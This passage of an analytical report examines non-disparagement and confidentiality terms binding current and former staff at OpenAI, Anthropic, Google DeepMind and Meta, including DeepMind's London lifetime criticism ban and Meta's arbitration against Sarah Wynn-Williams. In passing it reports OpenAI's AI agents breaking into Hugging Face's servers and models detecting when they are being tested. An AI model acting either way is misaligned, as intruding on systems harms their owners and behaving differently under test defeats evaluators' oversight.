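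Former employees gain less from the revision. The assurance about outside authorities is addressed to "you", which the policy defines as OpenAI's employees, agents, interns and others currently providing services. This wording covers fewer people than the "anyone" of 2024, though the difference may be accidental, and the law protects some reports by former staff regardless. The policy's examples of retaliation are firing, demotion, reduced duties, harassment and isolation, which all happen to current staff. Someone who has left would worry more about a lawsuit or a blocked share sale. Those could fall under the policy's general definition of retaliation, "any adverse action", if the former employee counted as "you".

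OpenAI's policy explicitly mentions former employees in an appendix for EU countries where the company has at least 50 employees. The appendix extends the policy's protections to everyone covered by the EU's Whistleblower Directive and acknowledges the directive's limited protection for disclosure to the media. Elsewhere, the policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct that staff should report. If researchers in Dublin and San Francisco gave a journalist the same document, their positions under the policy could therefore be quite different.

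The main text of the 2026 policy doesn't mention non-disparagement clauses either. OpenAI dealt with NDAs in its announcement of the revision instead, where it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets (OpenAI, 2026). It wrote that the latter "remains prohibited under confidentiality agreements for current and former employees", subject to the right to make protected disclosures, and cited the technology's importance to US national security. This is OpenAI's plainest published statement about what still binds former employees, and it confirms that the May 2024 release covered only criticism. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

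AIWI welcomed the revision and judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also warned that such internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly grant them and the employment contract does not disclaim them. US technology companies' contracts usually preserve full management discretion. AIWI advises anyone thinking of reporting a concern to first check their NDA, severance terms and equity agreement, which the company could sue to enforce.

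Anthropic published its own, much narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that other policies, then unpublished, covered violations of law and other misconduct. Reports go to the company's responsible scaling officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, and AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners. AIWI's summary mentions neither former employees nor NDAs. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches.

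Former staff may still be able to use Anthropic's reporting channel. In 2024, when the reporting policy was still internal, an employee said that the link to the outside platform was public and would work after someone had left. But those reports go to Anthropic. For former employees who want to speak publicly, the relevant promise is the one about employee agreements in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

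### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

According to AIWI, in December 2025 Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral, four of the six major AI companies it tracked, had published only fragments of a whistleblowing policy or none at all. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta were still on AIWI's list in late January 2026. The Information reported that a company it did not name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its request to publish.

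AIWI's count is poor evidence about exit terms at Meta and xAI. It covers reporting policies, and OpenAI published a detailed one that doesn't mention non-disparagement. A company could also have dropped its non-disparagement clause years ago, or never used one, and seen no reason to announce it. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies in the count.

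## The lifetime criticism ban in Google DeepMind's London contracts

The promises OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 mostly concerned documents that staff sign when they leave. At Google DeepMind in London, researchers had agreed when they joined to a lifelong ban on criticism. The ban became widely known on 3 November 2026, when the Washington Post described a UK employment contract it had reviewed. The ban continued after the employee left and had no end date, according to *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026), a Polish account of the Post's report.

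International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) recounts that the Post also interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One said that dozens of people had recently discussed the contracts on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised the clause openly, and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*.

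The lifetime criticism ban was very probably a standard term in Google DeepMind's London contracts. The direct evidence is limited to one contract and the accounts of two anonymous employees, but Google's reply to the Post supports it. The company said it had recently removed the wording that extended the ban beyond employment from new hires' contracts, which implies that earlier contracts contained it. Google also said that it does not enforce such restrictions against former employees. Its reply does not establish how long the clause was standard or for which jobs.

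### How staff came across the clause

The dispute gained momentum through Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined DeepMind in 2023, worked on AI for routing electricity through power grids, and resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the US and Israel. That week she told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life." Other Google employees told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC report at length.

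Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned from DeepMind earlier that month, posted on X about the ban. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) reproduces his post, which follows the BBC's wording almost exactly, so it is better read as an endorsement from a recent insider than as a separate account of the contract.

Liguori's former colleagues then reread their contracts, and many found the same restriction, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026). Many DeepMind staff had signed the clause as a condition of employment, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Few recruits expect to denounce their new employer, which helps explain why the clause had escaped attention. OpenAI, by contrast, presented its exit agreement as a new demand in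 people's last days at work, and some refused to sign it.

A DeepMind researcher who left in 2024 might have signed nothing on departure and still been bound for life by the criticism ban in their London employment contract. Asking former staff only about exit agreements would not have revealed the ban. OpenAI's reforms that year dealt with departure paperwork, and Anthropic mentioned employment contracts outside the US only as one of its "narrow" cases.

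DeepMind employees also can't turn the ban down when they leave, as someone offered severance can, because they accepted it years earlier in return for the job. But Google has less financial hold over former staff than OpenAI had. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, trade on a stock exchange, so former staff can sell theirs without Google's cooperation. They may still fear a lawsuit or harm to their careers, and Liguori told the BBC that people at Google worried about their careers.

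### What counts as criticism

Accounts differ on whom the clause protects. Liguori described a ban on criticising Google, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, describes a ban on employees sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. The difference could matter a good deal in a case like Liguori's, because a clause limited to DeepMind might not cover criticism of Google's cloud-computing deal with Israel. Steinhorn reports that Liguori shared the employment agreement as part of her public resignation, so its wording is no longer private.

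In her defence, Liguori told the BBC that "talking about facts is not criticizing", and later told Steinhorn that criticism is not disparagement. A lawyer might build a defence on either argument, but both look risky. A true fact can still reflect badly on a company, and the second argument fails if the contract does cover any negative opinion.

Some coverage also confuses the ban on criticism with a confidentiality clause. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, first calls it a non-disparagement agreement and then an NDA. This makes the staff's demand seem to allow more than it would. One employee told the Post that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms from AI, but if those harms are known only inside the company, describing them would probably breach a duty of confidentiality even if Google deleted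 the ban on criticism.

Deleting the clause would instead let people give their opinion of what is already public. In 2025, for example, Google dropped earlier commitments not to apply its AI to weapons and surveillance, according to Radar Digital. A former DeepMind researcher who called that decision reckless would breach the clause.

### Where UK law overrides the ban

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids a contract term only "in so far as" it would stop a whistleblower from making a protected disclosure, so the rest of the ban stands.

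Liguori's statements fall on both sides of that line. She told the BBC that Google's push into military AI made her ashamed to work there. That is an opinion, and whistleblowing law does not protect it. She also told Ette Media that people inside Google and an outside consultancy had warned the company in advance that Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, could facilitate human rights violations. That is information about a danger to people, and it might qualify for protection even though the danger is abroad.

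A worker who goes to the media must meet further conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in choosing the press. Normally the worker must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to expect reprisals or a cover-up. A tribunal or court would decide whether the worker had met these conditions only after the worker had spoken.

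This is why the researchers still fear a lawsuit, as Jornal 24 Horas reports, despite a law meant to protect them. One of the Post's two sources went further: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That motive doesn't follow, since companies often copy old wording from one template to the next without thinking about it. But the clause can deter people whatever Google's motive was. A court might well refuse to enforce it against a warning about danger and still enforce it against an essay calling the company's leaders irresponsible, so a cautious person would avoid both.

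### Google's assurance and the staff's answer

A Google executive told employees that the company does not apply the restriction to people who have left, but news reports word this differently. International Business Times reports that Google "does not enforce" the restriction, which describes its practice. The A.V. Club reports that Google does not plan to enforce it, which describes its intentions. Ette Media reports that the executive said the clause would not be enforced. Only this last version is a promise, and a former employee facing a claim would want it in writing.

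None of these versions helps current staff, and neither does the change for new hires. Google removed the part of the ban that outlasted the job, so a researcher who joins on the new terms apparently still may not criticise the company while working there. People who have resigned can also still be current staff, because UK employees usually serve a notice period. Liguori spoke to the BBC in the same week that she resigned. If she was still serving notice, an assurance about former employees would not have covered her.

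Google's spokesperson told the Post that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and Google pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. Those channels may be good, but employees who use them are complaining to the company they want to criticise.

The staff want Google to remove the clause from contracts people have already signed. They argue that an executive's assurance leaves them uncertain about what they may say. They have some reason to worry, because under English law a company can sometimes withdraw a promise not to enforce a contract by giving reasonable notice. A signed deed of release would end the doubt, even if the person released gave nothing in return. Amending the contracts of current staff should be just as simple, because few employees would object to losing the restriction.

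Spider's Web points out that criticising an employer doesn't make an employee impartial, and that critics may misjudge a risk or not know the full business context. Google is entitled to answer them, and readers should bear in mind that the critics may be wrong. But it is hard to see how this justifies a lifetime ban on criticism, especially one that Google no longer asks new recruits to accept.

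So far Liguori's experience fits what Google says about enforcement. She told Ette Media that the real limits on speaking out differ from those people perceive. Steinhorn interviewed her for an article published about six weeks after she resigned, and it mentions no legal action against her. But hers is a single, well-publicised case. Suing her in the middle of a union campaign would have badly damaged Google's reputation, and a less prominent critic in a quieter year could not count on the same restraint.

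### Who is bound, and whether the contracts will change

Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds, but the union campaign gives a rough idea of the size of the workforce. On 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would qualify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for London.

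Both figures probably include recent recruits on the new terms, and both exclude former employees, so neither is a count of the people bound. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it is unclear when the clause entered the contracts. If it dates from the early years, many former employees could still be bound.

It is also unclear whether Google's US staff have similar terms. The BBC's sources spoke of Google employees' contracts in general, but the contract the Post reviewed was British. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner attacked Google's handling of its Pentagon deal. The essay includes a photograph of him outside a Google office in San Francisco. It does not show that American contracts contain no ban, because Liguori was just as outspoken while bound by one.

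Liguori told Steinhorn that her own research had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. She may be right as of late 2026, since OpenAI has released most of its former staff. But the other companies' contracts are mostly private, so she could have checked only what had leaked or what people told her.

Google's existing contracts were unchanged in early November, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that the company was looking to amend them retroactively and attributed this to Liguori's campaign. Steinhorn named no source and quoted no confirmation from Google, so the report is best treated as a sign that the company is considering a change.

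The union may not be able to force Google to negotiate over the ban. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that employees may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which projects they work on. UK law limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to go further, so Google could refuse to discuss the ban on the same grounds.

An amendment might also miss people who have already left. Google can change its current staff's contracts all at once, but a former employee would need a separate release, like the letters OpenAI sent in May 2024.

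## What former employees report about their own terms

Within nine days of OpenAI's letter of 23 May 2024, a group of outsiders publicly asked former employees what they had signed. The group's post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, came with a spreadsheet of people who had left the company and invited anyone on it who was free to criticise OpenAI to say so.

### The list of 500

The compilers gathered as many names of former OpenAI staff as they could, partly from AI Watch, a website that tracks people in the field, and looked up where each person now worked. They estimated that over 500 people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreement. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from it.

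They borrowed the idea of a canary from telecoms companies. A US company that receives a secret government demand for customer data is often barred from disclosing it. Some companies therefore publish a statement that they have never received such a demand, and take it down if one arrives. In the OpenAI version, people who were free to speak would say so, which would make the silence of the rest more noticeable.

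The figure of 500 is a count of employees who left. The compilers thought most of them had signed exit terms, because refusing could cost so much equity, but they had no signed documents to count. They also called their list incomplete.

The post had named several people who now worked in AI policy or safety testing, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be especially awkward. Corrections soon followed, and the compilers later removed four of the names. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute, Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service and Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said they had never signed. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, had signed but reported that OpenAI had recently released her. A footnote lists four more people who were not bound. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Gretchen Krueger,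 Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger either did not sign or never received the agreement.

The seven non-signers barely reduce the total of 500, but they outnumber the five people who reported a release, so signing may have been less universal than the compilers assumed. The comparison exaggerates how common not signing was, because people who never signed had no agreement to stop them from answering. Still, some of their reasons for not signing would apply to other former employees. One commenter had left OpenAI before any equity vested, so the company had no vested equity to threaten. Piper, who took part in the discussion, thought Irving's case was some evidence that OpenAI had not imposed the agreement uniformly in every period.

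The post's footnote puts the number of people free of the terms at seven, but the five releases and the four people it names add up to nine. The compilers probably updated one number but not the other as replies arrived.

### What silence is worth

Few former employees confirmed that OpenAI had released them, so the compilers inferred that it had probably not written to everyone. Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher who had disputed their reading of the contract, thought there were more ordinary explanations. OpenAI had released him, and he believed it had released most other former staff too. He suggested that some were still deciding what to say or worried about other forms of retaliation, and that most did not want to be associated with a controversy. Many had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway, so they may not have thought the release worth announcing.

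Another former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email lifting the ban on criticism and wanted to acknowledge it publicly. But the email did not lift the secrecy clause, so saying "OpenAI released me" would have revealed an agreement the person had promised not to mention. The person asked the human resources department for permission and got it, but others may not have thought to ask.

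The doubters accepted that ordinary staff might stay quiet about their exit terms. They were more surprised by the silence of people in policy and safety-testing jobs, who had good reason to clear up any suspicion that those terms restricted what they could say.

The disagreement is largely about how many people who are free to speak would say so. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 former employees are bound and 500 are free, and that 2% of the bound people and 10% of the free people speak out. All of these numbers are assumptions. Under them, 490 bound people and 450 free people stay silent, so someone's silence raises the chance that they are bound only from 50% to about 52%.

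If 80% of the people free to speak did so, as might be expected of people in policy posts, only 100 of them would stay silent. Then 490 of the 590 silent people, or about 83%, would be bound.

If Piper was right that OpenAI released nearly everyone, 5% may be a better starting estimate than 50% for the share of former employees still bound.

| Share of free people who would speak | Chance that a silent person is bound, if 50% of all leavers are | The same, if 5% of all leavers are |
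|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 52% | 5% |
| 80% | 83% | 21% |

The list gives a rough estimate of how often former employees who are free say so. If nearly all of the 500 were free, only about 2% of them had said so when the compilers counted, and at that rate a person's silence is no evidence of whether they are free. The compilers counted very early, though, so the share may have risen later.

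People in policy jobs did reply more often. The post named at least nine of them at various times, and four replied. If the other five were also free to speak, 44% of the free people had spoken. At that rate, the example gives a 64% chance that a silent person is bound if the starting estimate is 50%, or 8% if it is 5%. This supports the doubters' view that silence is stronger evidence of being bound in these jobs, but nine people is a tiny sample. One of the five who had not replied, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, may have had one of the mutual agreements that OpenAI excluded from its release, so the starting estimate for him should be much higher than 5%.

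A commenter also pointed out a legal weakness in the canary idea. A telecoms canary is informative because the US government has little power to force a company to lie, but a private contract might be able to require a former employee to deny having signed it. The commenter conceded that it is hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie, but companies could draft future agreements with canaries in mind.

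### People who refused and people who signed

Kokotajlo's account is the best known. He told Piper that he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after gradually losing trust in its leaders' ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, risking vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's equity units, so refusing may have cost him nothing, but he could not have known that when he decided.

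Kokotajlo could discuss what OpenAI had asked of him because he had not signed. His account is good evidence of what OpenAI offered him but poor evidence of how others responded, because people who signed could not speak about it.

Barnes, who signed the agreement, wrote that it had probably never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She sold all of it in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She had also assumed that the ban could not cover true or reasonable criticism, because that seemed absurd. As far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties never affected what she said. The agreement probably still influenced her somewhat, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps promises and can be trusted with confidential information.

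She thought other things did more to suppress criticism, confidentiality agreements most of all. Companies also have informal power over critics, because they can collaborate with them less readily or make life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Hilton added that some people may never have noticed the ban when they signed.

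These accounts weaken the idea that hundreds of people stayed quiet only because they feared losing their equity. But they come from people who were willing to discuss the matter publicly, and nobody can be sure what those people would have said without the agreement. One participant in the discussion suggested looking for cases where someone in a position of trust said something bland about OpenAI and later turned out to have known of a problem that only the ban on criticism had kept them from mentioning. The discussion produced no such case, but one would be hard to find because most of what insiders know is confidential anyway.

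Former employees also reported that OpenAI's release emails differed. The person who had worked there in 2017 quoted the words "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". Another commenter quoted an email in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", a weaker promise that covers more of the contract. Barnes heard that OpenAI would release her from the same two provisions in her exit agreement and did not intend to enforce them in other documents she had signed. She was unsure of the email's legal status. Two people who both say they were released may therefore have different protection.

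An online critic's second-hand account prompted Anthropic's 2024 statement. The critic cited private information and would not say whether the source was breaking a contract by revealing the secret agreements. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 then confirmed having signed one, but did not think they were the critic's source. If that is right, at least two people had signed. The former employee had no clear evidence that anyone else had, and didn't think Anthropic had behaved that badly.

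A current Anthropic employee said in the discussion that they had reread their contract and found no such clause. Another participant replied that current OpenAI staff would have found nothing either, because OpenAI introduced its ban in the papers people signed when they left. Current employees can therefore be sincere and still not know what the company will ask of them when they leave.

### The *Right to Warn* letter

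The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's release. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Hilton. The six who signed anonymously were four current and two former OpenAI employees.

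The signatories wanted four commitments from AI companies, set out in the letter's text, which VentureBeat reprinted:

- The company would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- It would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise these concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
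- It would let them raise the same concerns publicly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first demand for most of its former staff. The last demand went much further, because it would create an exception to the duty of confidentiality, which OpenAI's release had left in place. It was also closer to the signatories' main complaint, which was about confidentiality.

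Platformer noted that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. Outsiders cannot tell from the letter alone whether confidentiality agreements held the signatories back or whether they had few details to give.

The anonymous signatures are also hard to interpret. The four current employees had jobs to protect. The two who had left may still have been bound by their exit terms, or OpenAI may have released them and they may have stayed anonymous to protect their careers or privacy.

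Some former staff later criticised OpenAI openly. In 2025 a group of them signed an open letter about its plan to escape the control of its non-profit parent, according to Fortune. Hilton, Kokotajlo and Krueger were among those who signed both the letter and a court brief accusing the company of betraying its original mission. Hilton had been bound by the ban until OpenAI released him, while Kokotajlo and Krueger never were, so the signatures alone do not show who had once needed permission.

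### The departures of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 115 million views by the next day. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, and that its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, had invited him.

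Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked losing equity he already owned. The interview with Coxon mentions no severance, ban on criticism or other exit agreement, though people who resign are often not offered one.

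Even if Coxon had signed a ban on criticism, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already required an exemption for safety concerns by the time he left. His warning is therefore poor evidence of whether the company still bans other criticism. He also did little to test the confidentiality clause. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and his examples of worrying behaviour, such as models detecting when they are being tested, were already widely known. He still owned equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, so he had more to fear financially from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

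David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI's 2024 exit contract banned "derogatory" statements, and that ban would very probably have covered his remark. The remark is consistent with OpenAI's promise to drop the ban from its standard exit papers, but he could instead have declined to sign whatever he was offered.

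OpenAI dismissed three other members of its safety staff around the same time: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who were researchers, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they published a four-page letter on 8 October disputing the accusation.

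Each also gave a separate account of the dismissal. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had asked to audit the incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not specify what the three had done.

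US employers most often offer money in return for silence when they dismiss someone, but press accounts of the dispute mention no separation agreement, severance or ban on criticism. OpenAI may have offered nothing, offered terms without a ban, or made an offer that the three refused or had not yet answered. It is also unclear what happened to their equity. The 2023 agreement for OpenAI's units let the company cancel the vested units of someone it removed for "Cause", and OpenAI has not said whether it still has a similar power.

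The dispute is more informative about confidentiality. The three criticised OpenAI publicly but took care to show that they had kept its secrets. They denied leaking concerns about a new model to The Information, and their letter emphasised that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also said the dismissals were making current employees "afraid to speak". That effect would not depend on exit terms, because firing people can deter their colleagues from speaking even if the company lets everyone criticise it after they leave.

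### Why one critic reveals little about the rest

A former employee who criticises a company might never have signed a ban on criticism, like Krueger, or might have obtained a release from one, like Hilton. The criticism might fall under an exemption, as Coxon's would have, or the critic might be bound and speak anyway, as Sofia Liguori did at Google DeepMind and Sarah Wynn-Williams did after leaving Meta. Someone reading a post on X can't tell these cases apart. The post shows that the critic felt able to make that criticism at that time.

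A former employee's public criticism is even weaker evidence about the terms of colleagues who left in the same month. Suppose a company offers ten departing researchers severance in return for silence, and nine accept. The tenth refuses, and is therefore free to publish an angry essay. Readers who infer from the essay that the company lets its former staff speak would be wrong about the other nine. The critic may also be richer than the others, already have a new job, or be so well known that the company would hesitate to sue.

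Reporters could learn much more by asking every former employee who criticizes a company whether it offered them an exit agreement, what it offered in return, and whether they signed. The answer "I can't discuss that" would also be informative, especially if the company says former employees are free to disclose these agreements.

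## Clauses tested in legal proceedings

Filings in a legal dispute between a company and a former employee can make the contract's exact wording public, and they show whether the company will enforce it. The best-documented example at a frontier AI company is Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams, author of the 2025 memoir *Careless People*. Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), not an AI researcher, and her book is mostly about the company's dealings with China, its role in Myanmar, its advertising to teenagers and the behaviour of its executives.

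### The severance agreement

Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams on 24 August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement two weeks later. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), the lawsuit she filed against Meta in June 2026, quotes several of the agreement's clauses. The suit gives only her side, but the quotations are probably accurate, because Meta has the contract and could easily expose a misquotation.

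Section 9 forbade her to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company, its staff, its products, its management or her own departure. The word "critical" makes this broader than OpenAI's 2024 ban, which covered derogatory statements calculated to harm the company's reputation. Section 9 exempted good-faith opinions only if they were "not disparaging" and she gave them in the course of later work. The company in turn promised not to issue critical statements about her.

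Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She says Meta also required her to sign in order to keep her family's health cover and claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on work expenses, including executives' hotel rooms.

Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, writes that the former employee agreed to the ban when she joined Meta. According to the complaint, the ban was in her 2017 severance agreement, so the case is not evidence that Meta, like Google DeepMind in London, has put such a ban in its employment contracts.

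### The emergency order

Meta began an arbitration on 7 March 2025, four days before the book's publication in the US, and asked for an emergency order. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing (Insurance Journal, 2025). She says Meta sent the notice to a defunct email address, although it had working addresses for her.

On 12 March the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen of the American Arbitration Association, granted most of what Meta requested. He ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and to stop making comments that the clause covered, "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false". He also told her to retract earlier comments as far as she could. He made no order against her publisher, Macmillan, which had not signed the severance agreement, and the book became a bestseller.

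Gowen's emergency order was provisional. He found that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits" (quoted by KQED), which is a prediction about the final ruling. He did not decide whether the book was false, and he left the question of breach to a later hearing. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order made no reference to the book's claims. Meta has described the order more strongly. Its spokesman Andy Stone said it affirmed that a "false and defamatory" book should never have been published, and the company later told Fortune (2026) that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement.

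The mutual promise gave Wynn-Williams little protection. Two days before the order, Stone wrote on X that the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". She calls that a breach of Meta's side of the agreement, but once the order was in force she could not answer him publicly.

On 31 March, Gowen refused to lift the order. According to the complaint, he suggested that she could not even talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat her statements publicly. She still testified to the US Senate nine days later, and Meta would not say whether it would seek a penalty for it.

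### Fifty thousand dollars a breach

The best-known figure in the case, $50,000, is the amount Meta claims in its complaint for each breach of the severance agreement. It is "liquidated damages", a sum fixed in advance so that the company need not prove what it lost. Meta also wants compensatory and punitive damages. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes the British MP Louise Haigh as saying instead that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of the order. According to the complaint, Meta has asked for a separate penalty of $1,500 for each breach of the order, plus its legal fees and any income she earned from the events concerned.

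Sixteen breaches of the agreement would cost Wynn-Williams more than the $780,000 she received. An arbitrator might count a book as one breach or as several hundred.

Meta applied for the $1,500 penalties in March 2026, after she appeared at British events to discuss subjects such as digital warfare and AI. She says she mentioned neither Meta nor her book. One of Meta's lawyers had attended an event and taken photographs. Meta complained that other people there had referred to the book or held up a copy, and that organisers had used its cover in publicity.

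A second arbitrator, who is handling the full case, confirmed that Wynn-Williams could speak about AI and her other subjects. In April, however, he said that she would probably break the order by appearing at an event where she knew, or should know, that her book would be on sale or that her presence would encourage sales. His remark concerned events, but her lawyers warned that the same reasoning could stop her going near the book even in an airport shop. Maitlis (2026), in *Emily Maitlis's diary*, writes that this restriction technically applies.

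At the Hay Festival in May 2026, Wynn-Williams sat silently through a panel discussion, and the organisers had agreed not to sell her book. Meta still asked for further penalties, arguing that the other panellists were critics of the company and that the controversy had increased sales of the book. She has also put off deciding whether to accept an invitation to speak about AI at the University of Michigan. The ban on criticising Meta has therefore made it risky for her to discuss AI policy in general.

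### Her challenge in court

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams asked a federal court in California to set aside the order and declare the severance agreement unenforceable. Her lawyers also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues, according to Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026).

Meta mainly argues that she signed voluntarily, took the money and must honor the agreement. She replies that she signed under duress, but financial pressure alone rarely voids a contract, and many dismissed employees sign because they need the severance. Her argument about the expenses is stronger. If Meta already owed her that money, it was using her own property as leverage, much as OpenAI did with vested equity. She also says that Meta never paid about $311,000 of the expenses, and that this breach released her from her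 own promises.

Her estoppel argument matters more to former staff of other AI companies. Wynn-Williams says she relied on two company statements when she decided to publish. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would stop forcing sexual-harassment claims into arbitration. In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses "that would prevent them from discussing workplace conduct".

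A former employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would also plead estoppel if the company went back on a promise not to enforce a clause. Meta's statements make a difficult test case because the 2022 statement describes employment agreements and does not mention severance agreements from five years earlier, and "workplace conduct" is a poor description of a book that is partly about China and Myanmar. OpenAI's letters went to named individuals and referred to their own contracts, so former employees could rely on them more easily, even if Wynn-Williams lost.

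She also argues that the order violates the First Amendment. The amendment restrains the government, so she has to persuade the court that it applies to an order from a private arbitrator. Her complaint cites California's Silenced No More Act, which prohibits exit agreements from banning disclosure of unlawful acts in the workplace. The law took effect in 2022, more than four years after she signed.

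In court on 20 August 2026, Meta argued that Wynn-Williams had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the payout. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October. Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London in late November. On 2 December, Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* described her as still under the order and forced to talk around the subject of her book.

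### Consequences for Meta's AI staff

Maitlis asks what will happen to the next employee of Anthropic, Google or Meta who "wants to scream but can't". The case partly answers this for Meta, which enforced a ban on criticism more than seven years after the employee signed it, without first having to show that anything she wrote was false. An AI researcher who accepted the same clause in a severance agreement should assume that Meta might enforce it again.

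The Wynn-Williams case doesn't show how many AI researchers have accepted the clause, and Meta may have changed its forms since 2017. The 2022 statement to shareholders is little help, because it would be consistent with a ban on criticising Meta's models or safety practices. Meta had unusually strong reasons to act against Wynn-Williams, who had written a memoir accusing named executives of serious misconduct, so it might not act against a researcher who posts a critical essay.

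### The labour board case

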